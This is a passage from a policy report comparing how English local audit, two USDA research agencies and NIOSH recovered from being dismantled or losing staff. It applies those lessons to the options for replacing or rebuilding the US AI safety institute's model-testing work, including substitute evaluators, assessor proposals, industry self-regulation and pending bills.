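In December 2024 the Labour government consulted on creating a Local Audit Office, similar to what Redmond had proposed four years earlier. In October 2025 a minister told MPs that "the local audit system is broken" and that all parties agreed on this, according to Hansard's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the government's announcement, *English devolution bill receives royal assent* (2026), listed the office among the bill's measures. Eichler reported on 1 December, in *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (2026), that the office had opened and would take on its full responsibilities in stages until April 2027.

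The office is a public body with a statutory purpose, but it answers to ministers. The secretary of state appoints its chair and can give it general directions after consulting it. The government's plan, *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025), ruled out directions about a specific authority. But by the launch, the secretary of state could ask the office to examine authorities whose accounts were persistently late or inadequate, and the office would publish a summary of its findings.

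The plan gave no expected cost. Ministers were to agree the budget in spring 2026, and the office would receive a government grant and charge fees for some of its work.

Much of the rebuilding reunites duties that the government had separated. The office takes over the audit code from the NAO and responsibility for audit quality from the Financial Reporting Council. In spring 2027 it is due to take over PSAA's staff, contracts and duty to appoint auditors. In June 2026 a Commons committee endorsed Butler, PSAA's chair, as the government's choice to chair the new office (Eichler, 2026, *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair*). These transfers save time because the office inherits people who already know the firms and the councils. It still has to recruit other staff, set up its own systems and find ways to bring more auditors into the field.

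The delay looks very different depending on where one starts counting:

| From | To the launch in December 2026 | To full responsibilities in April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pickles's announcement, August 2010 | 16 years 4 months | 16 years 8 months |
| The commission's closure, March 2015 | 11 years 8 months | 12 years |
| The Redmond Review, September 2020 | 6 years 3 months | 6 years 7 months |
| The consultation on a new office, December 2024 | 2 years | 2 years 4 months |

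As with OTA, politicians took much longer to decide on a replacement than officials took to set one up. But the restoration is incomplete, because audits will not be punctual for some time. In November 2026 the ministry was only starting to consult on publication deadlines for the 2028-29 and 2029-30 accounts.

The state has not yet rebuilt its own audit practice. The law's provisions on *Providers of audit services* now let the office carry out audits itself if it arranges for independent people to inspect them. The government has promised some form of public provision to relieve the shortage of auditors, but its 2025 plan postponed the choice between an in-house team and a separate public company until after the office had opened. PSAA has meanwhile extended its contracts with private firms to 2030, which keeps audits going while the office gets established. A new public practice would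 have to recruit from the same small group of experienced auditors as those firms, some of which took on the commission's staff in 2012.

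## The relocation of two US Department of Agriculture research agencies

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) moved most posts in two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment and the Audit Commission, both agencies kept their missions and kept operating, but more than half of their staff left. The case therefore shows the effect of losing staff alone. Both agencies regained their earlier size in under three years, but two years after the move most of their employees were still new.

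### The agencies and the reasons for the move

The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists and studies farming, food and the rural economy. Its outlook reports on commodity markets take about four weeks to write, while its research reports and journal articles can take up to two years. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) funds research by others. In 2021 and 2022 it awarded about $2 billion a year, partly through competitions and partly through "capacity grants", which universities and other institutions receive under formulas set by law.

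Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue announced in August 2018 that both agencies would leave the Washington area. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) records the department's three reasons. Officials said living costs and long commutes made it hard to recruit and keep scientists and economists in Washington. They wanted staff closer to farmers and agricultural universities. They also expected to save taxpayers nearly $300 million in rent and pay over 15 years.

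Perdue chose Kansas City in June 2019, and employees had until 30 September to decide whether to go. The plan moved 294 of NIFA's 315 positions and 253 of ERS's 329.

Critics suspected that Perdue moved the agencies to make people leave. According to KCUR's *These research agencies still haven’t recovered after they were forced to move* (2021), the Trump administration turned to relocation after Congress refused to make deep cuts to USDA's research agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020) notes that even after the move, the administration asked for an ERS staff 41% smaller than in 2018. This evidence fits the critics' account but does not prove it, and both agencies soon began hiring replacements.

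The department had good warning of the departures. ERS employees had estimated that 65% to 75% of staff would leave if the agency moved beyond commuting distance, and NIFA employees had warned that productivity might suffer for two years. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 75% of the affected employees declined to move.

USDA's savings estimate nevertheless assumed that nobody would leave. Officials said departures would be about the same in all four shortlisted cities, so counting them would not have changed the choice. If they were right, USDA could reasonably ignore departures when comparing the cities, but not when estimating the savings or deciding whether to move at all. USDA also objected that GAO had judged its analysis partly by guidance issued after the decision. The department did get some of the savings it wanted. Officials said it had paid no rent in Kansas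 City for two years because of incentives available to its landlord.

### Headcount and experience

GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) gives the number of permanent full-time staff at the end of each fiscal year, on 30 September, and how many had worked at their agency for more than two years:

| End of September | ERS, all staff | ERS, more than two years | NIFA, all staff | NIFA, more than two years |
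|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 229 | 288 | 236 |
| 2019 | 210 | 177 | 197 | 165 |
| 2020 | 193 | 88 | 183 | 56 |
| 2021 | 246 | 83 | 246 | 51 |

The 2019 figures probably understate the initial loss. *What gets lost in the move*, Casebolt's analysis for the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, used monthly figures and found that NIFA had only 97 permanent full-time staff in September 2019 and that ERS fell to a low of 144 in January 2020. Part of the difference may come from USDA's personnel system, which recorded some transfers late.

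By June 2022 ERS had 285 permanent full-time staff and NIFA had 323, so both had passed their 2018 levels within two years and nine months of the move. But ERS had been shrinking since at least 2015, when it had 317 staff, and it was still below that level. NIFA was slightly above its 2015 level of 321.

Experience recovered much more slowly than headcount. In September 2021 ERS had 90% of its 2018 headcount but only 36% as many employees with more than two years at the agency. NIFA had 85% of its 2018 headcount and 22% as many employees with more than two years there. Employees with two years or less made up 66% of ERS's staff and 79% of NIFA's, compared with 16% and 18% before the move.

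The two measures diverge because an agency can hire new staff faster than they can gain experience. NIFA hired 108 people in the year after the move and 78 the next. This restored most of its headcount, but none of the 186 could have spent more than two years there by September 2021. An agency that has regained its size may therefore have few people who remember why it works the way it does or who have handled similar problems before.

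Two years is also a low threshold. Recruits from 2020 who stayed would have passed it during 2022, so the share of newcomers probably fell quickly after GAO's figures end. But it would take far longer to replace the experience of someone who had followed the same market for twenty years.

However, many of the newcomers had probably held federal jobs before and already knew how the government worked. Casebolt found that average service fell from about 17 years in 2018 to between 8 and 10 years in 2021. If that average counted only time at the agency, NIFA's remaining long-serving staff would need to have averaged more than 30 years there. The figure more likely includes earlier federal jobs.

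The loss of managers slowed the agencies' rebuilding. Between September 2018 and September 2020, the number of managers and supervisors fell from 32 to 20 at ERS and from 38 to 25 at NIFA. Agency officials told GAO they had too few managers to help make hiring decisions. A year later, ERS had 31 managers, but NIFA had only 27, even though it had more scientists and grants specialists than before the move. An agency's total headcount therefore may not reveal a shortage in the posts it most needs to fill.

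### Why NIFA lost more experience

NIFA lost more of its experienced staff than ERS did, probably because it moved more of its posts. The plan let 76 ERS positions stay in the Washington area but only 21 NIFA positions, and in September 2021, 77 ERS employees and 20 NIFA employees still worked there. ERS also kept many of its economists, whose number fell from 165 to 129 before recovering to 168.

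NIFA then hired faster but was less successful at keeping people. In the 2021 fiscal year about 11% of its staff left, slightly more than the 10% who left in 2018. At ERS the rate fell from about 12% to 8%. The ERS figures give some support to the department's claim that a move would help it retain staff, although the pandemic and remote work had changed the job by then.

### Reports and grants

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The number of research reports fell to about half the usual level, according to Casebolt, and the delayed work included studies of the opioid epidemic, obesity and herbicide damage on neighbouring farms. The number of journal articles fell by more than half, according to *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023), a summary of GAO's findings.

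The number of outlook reports held steady because the law requires them and managers gave them priority. The reports may still have become less useful in ways that a count would not show. In an internal list of expected effects, the Economic Research Service warned that if key staff left before their replacements were trained, most reports would be shorter, with fewer special articles and, in some cases, no tables. The example also suggests that when an agency shrinks, a legal requirement can protect one task at the expense of others, but no law requires the US AI safety institute's reports.

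NIFA's grants were late by weeks or months. The median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235 for proposals submitted in the 2019 fiscal year. By the end of March 2020, NIFA had funded 53% of that year's grants, down from 65% at the same point a year earlier and 75% or more in the three years before that, so the decline had begun before the move. By the end of June, NIFA had funded 98%.

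NIFA's capacity grants show how much can depend on a few people. The agency lost seven of its eight budget staff in the 2019 fiscal year. By 31 March 2020, none of its 454 capacity grants for the year had received a payment, compared with 99% by the same date in 2019. NIFA borrowed five budget staff from another USDA agency at times, and had replaced all seven of the staff it lost by the end of March. By the end of May, it had made payments on 98% of the grants.

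Katherine Smith Evans, a former head of ERS, was too pessimistic when she concluded after the move that the agencies' ability to do their work "doesn't exist anymore", as quoted in WNYC's *USDA Research Agencies 'Decimated' By Forced Move*. In 2021 NIFA paid all its capacity grants on time and processed competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years, and ERS published roughly as many research reports as it had before the move. ERS economists published 112 journal articles in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the agency's *ERS Annual Report FY 2022*. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* found that by 2023 ERS was producing more reports than before the move.

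Measured output therefore recovered while most of the staff were still new. This suggests that an institution can do a good deal before it regains its old experience. The result is most convincing for NIFA, whose staff process thousands of grants under set procedures that a newcomer can learn. A rebuilt AI safety institute might recover just as quickly at running standard tests. Research at ERS is closer to designing new tests, and the number of publications is a weaker measure of that kind of work.

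### Changes in who worked there

The workforce did not regain its earlier composition. Between September 2018 and September 2021, the share of Black employees fell from 47% to 19% at NIFA and from 22% to 9% at ERS. The share of employees aged 40 or over fell from 81% to 67% at NIFA and from 75% to 58% at ERS. Officials told GAO that they had not specifically addressed these declines because neither group was underrepresented compared with the national civilian workforce.

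Morale fell sharply but may have recovered later. On a scale of 0 to 100, ERS's score for employee engagement and satisfaction dropped from 67 in 2018 to 37 in 2019, and NIFA's dropped from 45 to 20. By 2021 the scores had risen to 79 and 70, but many of the unhappiest employees had left by then. Casebolt also warns that changes in how analysts handled the survey data make it impossible to track the trend after the move.

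### What the figures cannot show

GAO measured how many reports ERS published and how fast NIFA awarded grants, but not whether the research was sound or the grants went to the best projects. Inexperienced staff could make mistakes that go unnoticed for years, but they could also bring newer methods and do better work than the people they replaced. A fair comparison would require experts to judge reports from before and after the move without knowing which were which, and nobody appears to have done this.

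The effects of the move are also hard to separate from those of remote work. In March 2020, less than six months after the move, USDA told staff to work from home as much as possible. In November 2021 it began to let the agencies recruit for some posts without specifying a work location. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022, and its total staff grew by 77 between September 2021 and June 2022. Officials said remote work had helped them recruit. NIFA therefore seems to have completed its recovery largely by hiring people who did not have to live in Kansas City, and the recovery might have taken longer if it had required them to.

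USDA never set measures for judging whether the move had met its aims. Without them, and without similar agencies in Washington to compare against, nobody can say how much of the recovery, or of ERS's better retention, was due to the Kansas City location.

### The second relocation

GAO made eight recommendations, including written plans for replacing key staff and wider consultation with employees before any future reorganisation. USDA generally agreed with them, but GAO still listed all eight as open in March 2025. In a separate legal decision, GAO found that USDA had broken the Antideficiency Act, a law on federal spending, by moving ERS without first properly notifying Congress, according to Federal Drive with Tom Temin's *After USDA Antideficiency Act violation, lawmakers push bill for more relocation oversight*.

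In July 2025 USDA proposed a much larger move, from Washington to five regional hubs. Federal News Network's *USDA expects fewer employees will refuse relocation* (2025) reports that Stephen Vaden, the deputy secretary, told senators the department had "learned some lessons" from the 2019 relocation. He predicted that well over half of the staff would move, according to Government Executive's *USDA says reorg disfavors layoffs, predicts most employees will accept relocations* (2025).

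The plan includes ERS and NIFA. In April 2026, USDA announced that it would move some of their remaining Washington posts to Kansas City and return posts that had moved there in 2019 but had since "sprawled across the country" (USDA 2026). The department said this would bring researchers closer to farmers and to the universities that train them. The move would also end the flexibility that had helped NIFA rebuild. Farm Policy News reported that in a survey by the union representing USDA researchers, 76% of members said they did not plan to move.

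The department's figures are more optimistic. In August it told a federal court that 64% of the 725 employees across several USDA agencies who had received relocation notices by then had accepted. Employees and unions dispute what that figure shows. Government Executive's *USDA employees dispute ‘inflated’ claim that most staff asked to relocate* (2026) reports that staff had to accept before they could request a hardship exemption, and that some accepted only to gain time to find another job. In September the judge let the moves proceed for now and told opponents to bring a separate lawsuit.

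Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported in *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* that USDA had not studied how many employees it might lose because of the new moves. The department planned to hire nearly 16,000 people during the year to offset expected departures, which could restore its headcount fairly quickly. But a former senior employee told NOTUS that the most skilled and longest-serving staff were likely to leave first, because they have the most options elsewhere.

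## The dismissal and recall of US workplace-safety researchers

In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told about 90% of staff at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) that it would eliminate their jobs. It did not offer them a choice between moving and leaving, as the Department of Agriculture did with its researchers. HHS recalled some within weeks and the rest after nine and a half months. Most were back at work by February 2026, but more than a fifth of the agency's staff had left.

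### What NIOSH does

NIOSH is part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency within HHS. It studies workplace hazards such as silica dust and toxic chemicals, while a separate agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), enforces safety rules. NIOSH had about 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to Healthcare Dive.

NIOSH's Pittsburgh laboratory tests and approves respirators, including N95 masks and firefighters' breathing devices. Like an AI safety institute, it examines companies' products and depends on regular contact with those companies. But its approval has legal force. TribLive reports that no other facility in the country can grant it, and that the law requires many employers to provide respirators. If a respirator model loses its approval, nobody may make, sell or use it under the old approval number, according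 to *NIOSH Announces Latest Voluntary Rescissions of Respirator Approvals* (2025) by AIHA, a professional association for workplace-health specialists. By contrast, AI developers in the US and UK can release a model without their national institute's approval.

NIOSH's field investigations are more like an AI safety institute's work. Workers, unions or employers can ask NIOSH to examine a workplace, and its staff recommend changes that the employer does not have to make.

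### The layoff notices and the lawsuits

The first dismissal notices reached NIOSH staff, including the director, John Howard, at about 5 a.m. on 1 April 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, was cutting about 10,000 jobs across his department and said it would "do more, a lot more, with less". According to a union lawsuit summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Nurses United v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr*, more than 400 notices went out on 1 April and another 400 on 2 May. In the Pittsburgh office that studies hazards to miners, 221 of 222 employees were to lose their jobs, according to ISHN's *Rescuing NIOSH*.

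The notices set termination dates in June and July, which gave opponents time to sue. Harry Wiley, a West Virginia coal miner with early black lung disease, sued on 7 April. Federal law entitles coal miners to screening for the disease and lets those who show signs of it transfer to less dusty work. HHS had told the staff who ran the screening and transfer programmes to leave. The government argued that the programmes had stopped only temporarily, as part of a reorganisation.

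On 13 May Judge Irene Berger ordered HHS to restore NIOSH's Respiratory Health Division in Morgantown, West Virginia, with no gap in the services that Congress required (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Wiley v. Kennedy*). Her reasoning was similar to the argument about tacit knowledge, since she found that nobody else could take over such specialised work "without a period of transition and training" (Bloomberg Tax, *HHS Must Restore Fired Coal Safety Researchers, Judge Says*).

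Kennedy told Congress the next day that he had reinstated 328 people. They included staff in Morgantown and Cincinnati and at the health programme for survivors of the September 11 attacks, according to Safety+Health's *Labor unions file lawsuit against HHS to restore NIOSH*. He also said respirator approvals would continue. But he soon proposed cutting NIOSH's budget by about 80%, which would have ended the approval programme whose staff he had just recalled.

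The other employees spent the rest of the year on paid leave. In July the Supreme Court allowed many federal layoffs to go ahead, but a separate injunction won by a group of states still protected NIOSH's staff. In January 2026 HHS told some employees that their dismissal was permanent, according to *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency's Future* by LHSFNA, a construction workers' health and safety fund. Days later, on 13 January, HHS revoked all the remaining dismissal notices, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Notice of Factual Developments Relevant to Plaintiffs' Claims* (2026) confirms.

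HHS did not explain the reversal. The lawsuits probably contributed, since the department risked losing them. Members of both parties had also asked for the staff back, and Congress was about to give NIOSH $366.8 million for 2026, slightly more than the year before, instead of the $73.2 million the president had requested.

### How many people returned

HHS has not published how many employees returned. In a court filing, it said only that it reinstated "hundreds" in January. Johnson (2026), in *'Wonderful news!' 600+ NIOSH Employees Are Reinstated*, puts that group at more than 600. With the 328 from May, that makes more than 900 people recalled. UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* gives a lower figure of about 873 positions. Both count revoked notices, and some recipients had already found other work.

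Johnson reports that 233 people, about 22% of the staff, had retired, resigned, transferred or otherwise left in the year to January 2026. That implies the workforce fell from about 1,060 to about 830. In February the National Association of Manufacturers, citing Politico, said most of the laid-off workers were back at work.

Some of the 233 would have left anyway. The two agriculture research agencies lost 10% to 12% of their staff in 2018, before their relocation. If NIOSH's usual rate was similar, the layoffs caused about half of its departures. In a normal year, though, NIOSH could have hired replacements and had the departing staff train them.

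The delay also made the loss worse. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Team Derailed Corporate America's Most Valuable Consultant* (2025) reported in September that more than one in six employees (about 17%) had resigned that year. The share seems to have grown by about five percentage points in the four months before the recall.

According to union stewards quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back* (2026), the mining research division in Spokane, Washington, lost about a quarter of its staff. A second division there, which studies dangerous jobs such as commercial fishing and wildland firefighting, lost about half, including its director and deputy director.

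*Brief of Amicus Curiae American Industrial Hygiene Association* (2026), filed in court in June, put the share of staff still affected by the layoffs at about 62%. That figure is probably out of date, because HHS had revoked every layoff notice in January and 62% is close to the share of staff who were on leave until then.

### What stopped and when it resumed

NIOSH's website announced in April 2025 that it had stopped accepting requests to approve respirators, screen miners, investigate firefighters' deaths and visit workplaces. The work restarted at very different times:

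| Work | Staff recalled | What is known about the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator approvals | May 2025 | resumed on 15 May 2025 |
| Black lung screening | May and June 2025 | still incomplete in late June 2025 |
| Mining research in Spokane | January 2026 | restarting with fewer staff |
| Field investigations | some may have returned in May 2025, the rest in January 2026 | no clear date |

The respirator laboratory had about 100 applications in progress when it stopped work, CBS News reported. It could not certify equipment to new firefighting standards, refund manufacturers' fees or warn buyers about counterfeits. *NIOSH Staffing Cuts Reversed*, from ISEA, the trade association for safety equipment makers, dates the restart to 15 May, so the halt lasted about six weeks.

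Approvals then became faster than before the layoffs. The average application took 100 days in 2024 and 65 days from mid-May 2025, according to NIOSH figures in Lab Manager's *NIOSH Updates Respirator Approval Program to Speed Certifications and Curb Counterfeits*. NIOSH credited simpler procedures, staff trained to do more than one job, and earlier help for applicants. Textile World's *AMMA Welcomes NIOSH Turnaround as Joint Win for Trump Administration and American* reports that NIOSH issued 528 new approvals in 2025. The laboratory had made about 590 approval decisions a year from 2021 to 2023, though the two counts may not cover the same things.

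These figures give some support to Kennedy's claim that NIOSH could do more with less, and they are good evidence against any lasting delay in approvals. But it is unclear how applications that waited through the halt were counted in the average. A drop in applications would also shorten the queue, and at least one manufacturer, Dentec, held back a new respirator because it was unsure of the laboratory's future.

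Processing times also leave out the laboratory's other work. In September 2025 Bloomberg Law reported that the laboratory's staff were checking factories by video because they had no permission to travel. It also reported that they had lost supply contracts and that the colleagues who used to help them test new threats were still on leave. Eric Axel, who heads an association of medical manufacturers, said the laboratory had pulled back from research and education and was "a micro version of what it used to be".

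Black lung screening took longer to recover. On 2 June Howard certified to the court that at least 50 people in the Respiratory Health Division had their jobs back, according to The Jackpot's *NIOSH Head*, a repost of a news report. But NIOSH had not yet restarted its X-ray readings or sent its mobile clinic back to the coalfields, according to a complaint in The Jackpot's *Jobs for Black Lung Screening Are Back, but Questions Remain Over Full*. On 22 June The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the programme was still trying to restart. Although the returning staff were experienced and had been away for about two months, they could not restore the service immediately.

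The mining researchers in Pittsburgh and Spokane waited even longer. Berger wrote that the law required the kind of research they did, but her order did not name their offices, and HHS did not recall them with the others. The Economic Research Service protected the reports the law required while its other research fell behind, but at NIOSH a legal duty helped most when a court order applied it to a particular office.

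The layoffs also affected the federal mine safety agency. It delayed enforcing an already approved rule to protect coal miners from silica dust, partly because it feared that the cuts at NIOSH would leave mines short of reliable respirators.

### What the recall could not restore

The recall came too late for some time-sensitive work. NIOSH's heat experts had done the research behind a proposed OSHA rule on extreme heat, but they were still on leave when OSHA held hearings on it in the summer of 2025, so they could not answer the business groups that criticised the rule there.

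NIOSH also had devices in mines that kept recording signs of possible cave-ins when nobody was left to review the data. Returning staff could study the old readings, but any warning in them would have come too late for the miners working there at the time.

In Morgantown, scientists looked for new homes for their laboratory animals and killed the mice they could not place. Jerry Poplin, a former science manager in Spokane, said important equipment had gone without maintenance. He also said outside partners had lost trust in working with the government, a loss that may take longer to repair than the equipment.

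The layoffs interrupted research on mould and heart disease, on lung damage from cutting artificial stone, and on the effects of long-lasting industrial chemicals on fetal health. A study of chemicals in nail salons ended while it was recruiting volunteers. NIOSH disbanded the team that sets recommended exposure limits while the team was revising the limit for lead. A report on protecting workers from wildfire smoke stopped at the draft stage. Staff who return can easily resume a draft, but they cannot go back and take the regular measurements that a study missed.

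Some tasks depended on one person. Jerald Ovesen was the only toxicologist overseeing NIOSH's list of drugs that are hazardous to the health workers who handle them. After receiving a layoff notice, he joined a consulting firm. NIOSH still has the published list, but a successor would have to learn how Ovesen decided which drugs belonged on it.

Poplin left for a university post after six months of uncertainty, and NIOSH may struggle to replace the researchers it has lost. Supervisors told Tristan Victoroff, an epidemiologist and union steward in Spokane, that they could not hire freely for the empty posts. Mining companies also pay better, and Victoroff's colleague Brad Seymour said many younger researchers had left for private firms where they could build a career.

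It is too early to tell how much research NIOSH has permanently lost. Many of its studies take years, so a paper published in 2026 may describe work finished before the layoffs. There appears to be no public comparison of the agency's research or field investigations before and after the recall. NIOSH is making long-term commitments again. In September 2026 it awarded $8.5 million for a training centre that will run until 2031, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Awards $8.5 Million for Occupational Safety and Health Training* (2026).

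NIOSH's legal protection is less certain. The court put Wiley's lawsuit on hold in January 2026 and the unions dropped theirs in March, but the states' case was still open in June. Congress's spending bill for 2026 included wording to protect the programmes and staff that NIOSH had in seven states before the layoffs, but the bill covered only one year. In November, Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) still described the outlook for both agencies as uncertain.

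### Why so much survived

NIOSH recovered quickly mainly because the government never completed the dismissals. The courts kept most of the staff on the payroll, so HHS could recall them by email instead of advertising their jobs. The laboratories were still standing, and their files had not been archived. Paying hundreds of researchers for months to do no research was expensive, but it in effect mothballed the institute, though by accident and with poor planning. If HHS had completed the layoffs in the summer of 2025 and then changed its mind in January, it would have had to compete with the researchers' new employers to get them back.

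Industry groups also defended the agency. The US Chamber of Commerce joined manufacturing and mining lobbies in asking Kennedy to stop the layoffs, and safety equipment makers helped organise a letter with 460 signatories. Manufacturers could not sell a new respirator as approved without the laboratory. This may explain why respirator approvals resumed after six weeks, while mining research, which also had industry support but no product awaiting a certificate, took more than nine months to resume. Technology companies supported the US AI institute when it faced layoffs in 2025, but they could have kept releasing models if it had closed.

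An AI safety institute might also find it harder to get its people back. Most of the US institute's staff were still on probation in early 2025, so they could not have counted on nine months of paid leave. After that long away, AI testers would have returned to models they had never seen, whereas the recalled NIOSH scientists returned to hazards that had barely changed, such as the lung damage caused by silica dust.

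## Other evaluators and the proposals to rebuild the US institute

The toxicologist who left NIOSH for a consulting firm still knew which drugs are hazardous to health workers, and the government could still pay for his advice. AI testers who leave an institute also keep their skills, and many go on testing models for a security agency, a non-profit or a company. If the state can still use their skills, weakening one office may reduce its oversight capacity only a little. That depends on whether other bodies can supply what the institute did: skilled staff, access to unreleased models, independence from developers, and enough authority to make someone act on a result.

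### Who else can test a model

The NSA is the obvious substitute for the institute on cyberattacks. It has skilled hackers and knows about attack methods that no public body can discuss. Executive Order 14409 also gave it a formal say in how the government treats a new model, which the institute lacks. But a classified score is of little use to a hospital choosing a model, and the Congressional Research Service notes that developers can refuse the order's review. The review also covers only cyber capabilities, so it cannot replace the institute's work on chemistry or biology.

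Non-profit evaluators publish more. METR's November 2026 estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months is available to any government. METR relies mainly on donations, while Apollo Research has also worked for paying clients such as the UK taskforce. Their weak point is access to models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that METR, Apollo and a similar group, Transluce, "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". A developer that dislikes their findings can refuse them access next time, with less risk than if it refused a government, which might respond with stricter rules.

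Companies can help build tools, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test, DualChem. FedScoop reports that Scale contributed skill in building tests and the institute contributed knowledge of the risks. In research agreements of this kind, US law lets the government provide staff and equipment but not money, so Scale had to cover its own costs. Max Fenkell of Scale said the company could repeat the work in any field the government cares about, but that officials would have to analyse the results and decide what to do. His offer therefore depends on the government keeping its own experts. Scale also builds tests for private customers, which may make it reluctant to offend developers.

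The UK institute is the closest match in skills, and it has a memorandum with its American counterpart on sharing research and testing. But its influence comes from its place in the British government. According to Transformer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Neither connection obliges anyone in Washington to read its reports. In September, the White House interrupted the institute's access to new American models, which shows that the US government can cut itself off from British help.

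| Substitute | Who pays | Who can end access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | US taxpayers | developers |
| METR and Apollo Research | donors and some clients | developers |
| Scale AI | Scale and the US government, each for its own part | developers |
| UK institute | British taxpayers | developers, under pressure from the White House if it objects |

Neither these bodies nor the US institute can force a developer to hand over a model, so moving the work elsewhere would not lose any legal power. But each substitute provides only part of what the institute was meant to provide. The NSA has official standing but works largely in secret. METR publishes its findings, but nobody in government has to read them. Someone must still commission tests, compare the results and notice which dangers nobody is checking. England's local audit system had no such coordinator after the Audit Commission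 closed.

### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a more formal way to use outside expertise. Its proposal, which Mingyan Liu wrote in October 2026, responds to the NSA director's role in both setting the standard for powerful models and deciding which ones meet it. Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. The centres are non-profit organisations, some of them run by universities, that work mainly for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Liu names four with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

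The procedure would resemble FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. An outside assessor would check the evidence, and officials with security clearance would make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive a model early, because the executive order does not define who qualifies.

The centres' contracts restrict work for outside clients, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would judge. They already have technical staff and secure buildings, so Liu considers the extra cost manageable. The extra time may be a bigger problem, because each day spent on a second opinion would use up one of the 30 days allowed for the review.

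The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the companies. The Defense Department would pay them, and the NSA is part of that department, so a centre that found fault with the NSA's standard would be criticising its own sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department, whose work would include identifying AI security risks. This centre would avoid the conflict with the NSA, but officials would have to build it from nothing, while the four centres that Liu names could start much sooner.

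### Self-regulation and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has shown more interest in letting the industry set its own standards. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is charged with carrying out an accord between President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and more board oversight, and the accord encourages them to meet regularly to set safety standards.

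Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects this to lead to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he compares it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers. Clayton oversaw that authority when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

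The AI body would lack much of what gives the financial authority its legitimacy. Nguyen attributes that legitimacy to the authority's thousands of members and to a board with independent directors who represent the public. That legitimacy also rests on law, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Six AI companies that meet voluntarily could write standards that suit themselves, and any of them could leave. They would presumably also pay for the body.

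Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means. He thinks they would probably measure whether AI can improve itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how well people can control it. National security officials would also want to know whether models can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would worry about leaks of personal information. He therefore proposes that a national laboratory or research centre help choose what to measure, and that government laboratories, hospitals, banks and public-interest groups join as advisers. If the companies rejected their advice, the advisers could complain publicly or to an official overseer.

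With those additions, the body could spread good testing methods faster than a small government office. But the overseer would need to understand the tests, so self-regulation would work better alongside a strong institute than as a replacement for one. The government has also begun to create demand for private evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will probably recruit from the same small group of people the institute needs.

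### The bills in Congress

In August 2026 a group of senators told the administration that a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Members of Congress have made five main proposals, some to strengthen the institute and others to give much of the responsibility to a new office. None had become law by early December.

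| Proposal | Money | Legal basis | Access to models | Start | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | up to $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | establishes the institute in law | voluntary, as now | 2027 financial year | passed a House committee in June; apparently no floor vote |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | up to $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | establishes the institute in law, outside NIST but within the Commerce Department | through licensed private auditors | 2027 financial year | sponsors turned to separate bills |
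| FRONTIER Act | none in the July version | a new under secretary in the Commerce Department | licensed private verifiers can see the largest developers' records | main rules due in 180 days in the July version | introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | unclear | a new regulator in the Commerce Department | approval required before release, with private verifiers | unclear | introduced on 3 December |
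| SAFE AI Act (draft) | unclear | a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for the institute | government evaluators inside companies | emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | discussion draft |

The AI Security and Innovation Act has the broadest support. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would leave the institute's work much as it is but make the institute harder for a future administration to abolish. The $20 million it would authorize is twice what Congress provided for 2026, but less than the Institute for Progress estimates a minimal version of the institute's tasks would cost. That sum is also only a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law each year. The Office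 of Technology Assessment, for example, still exists in law but has had no funding since 1995.

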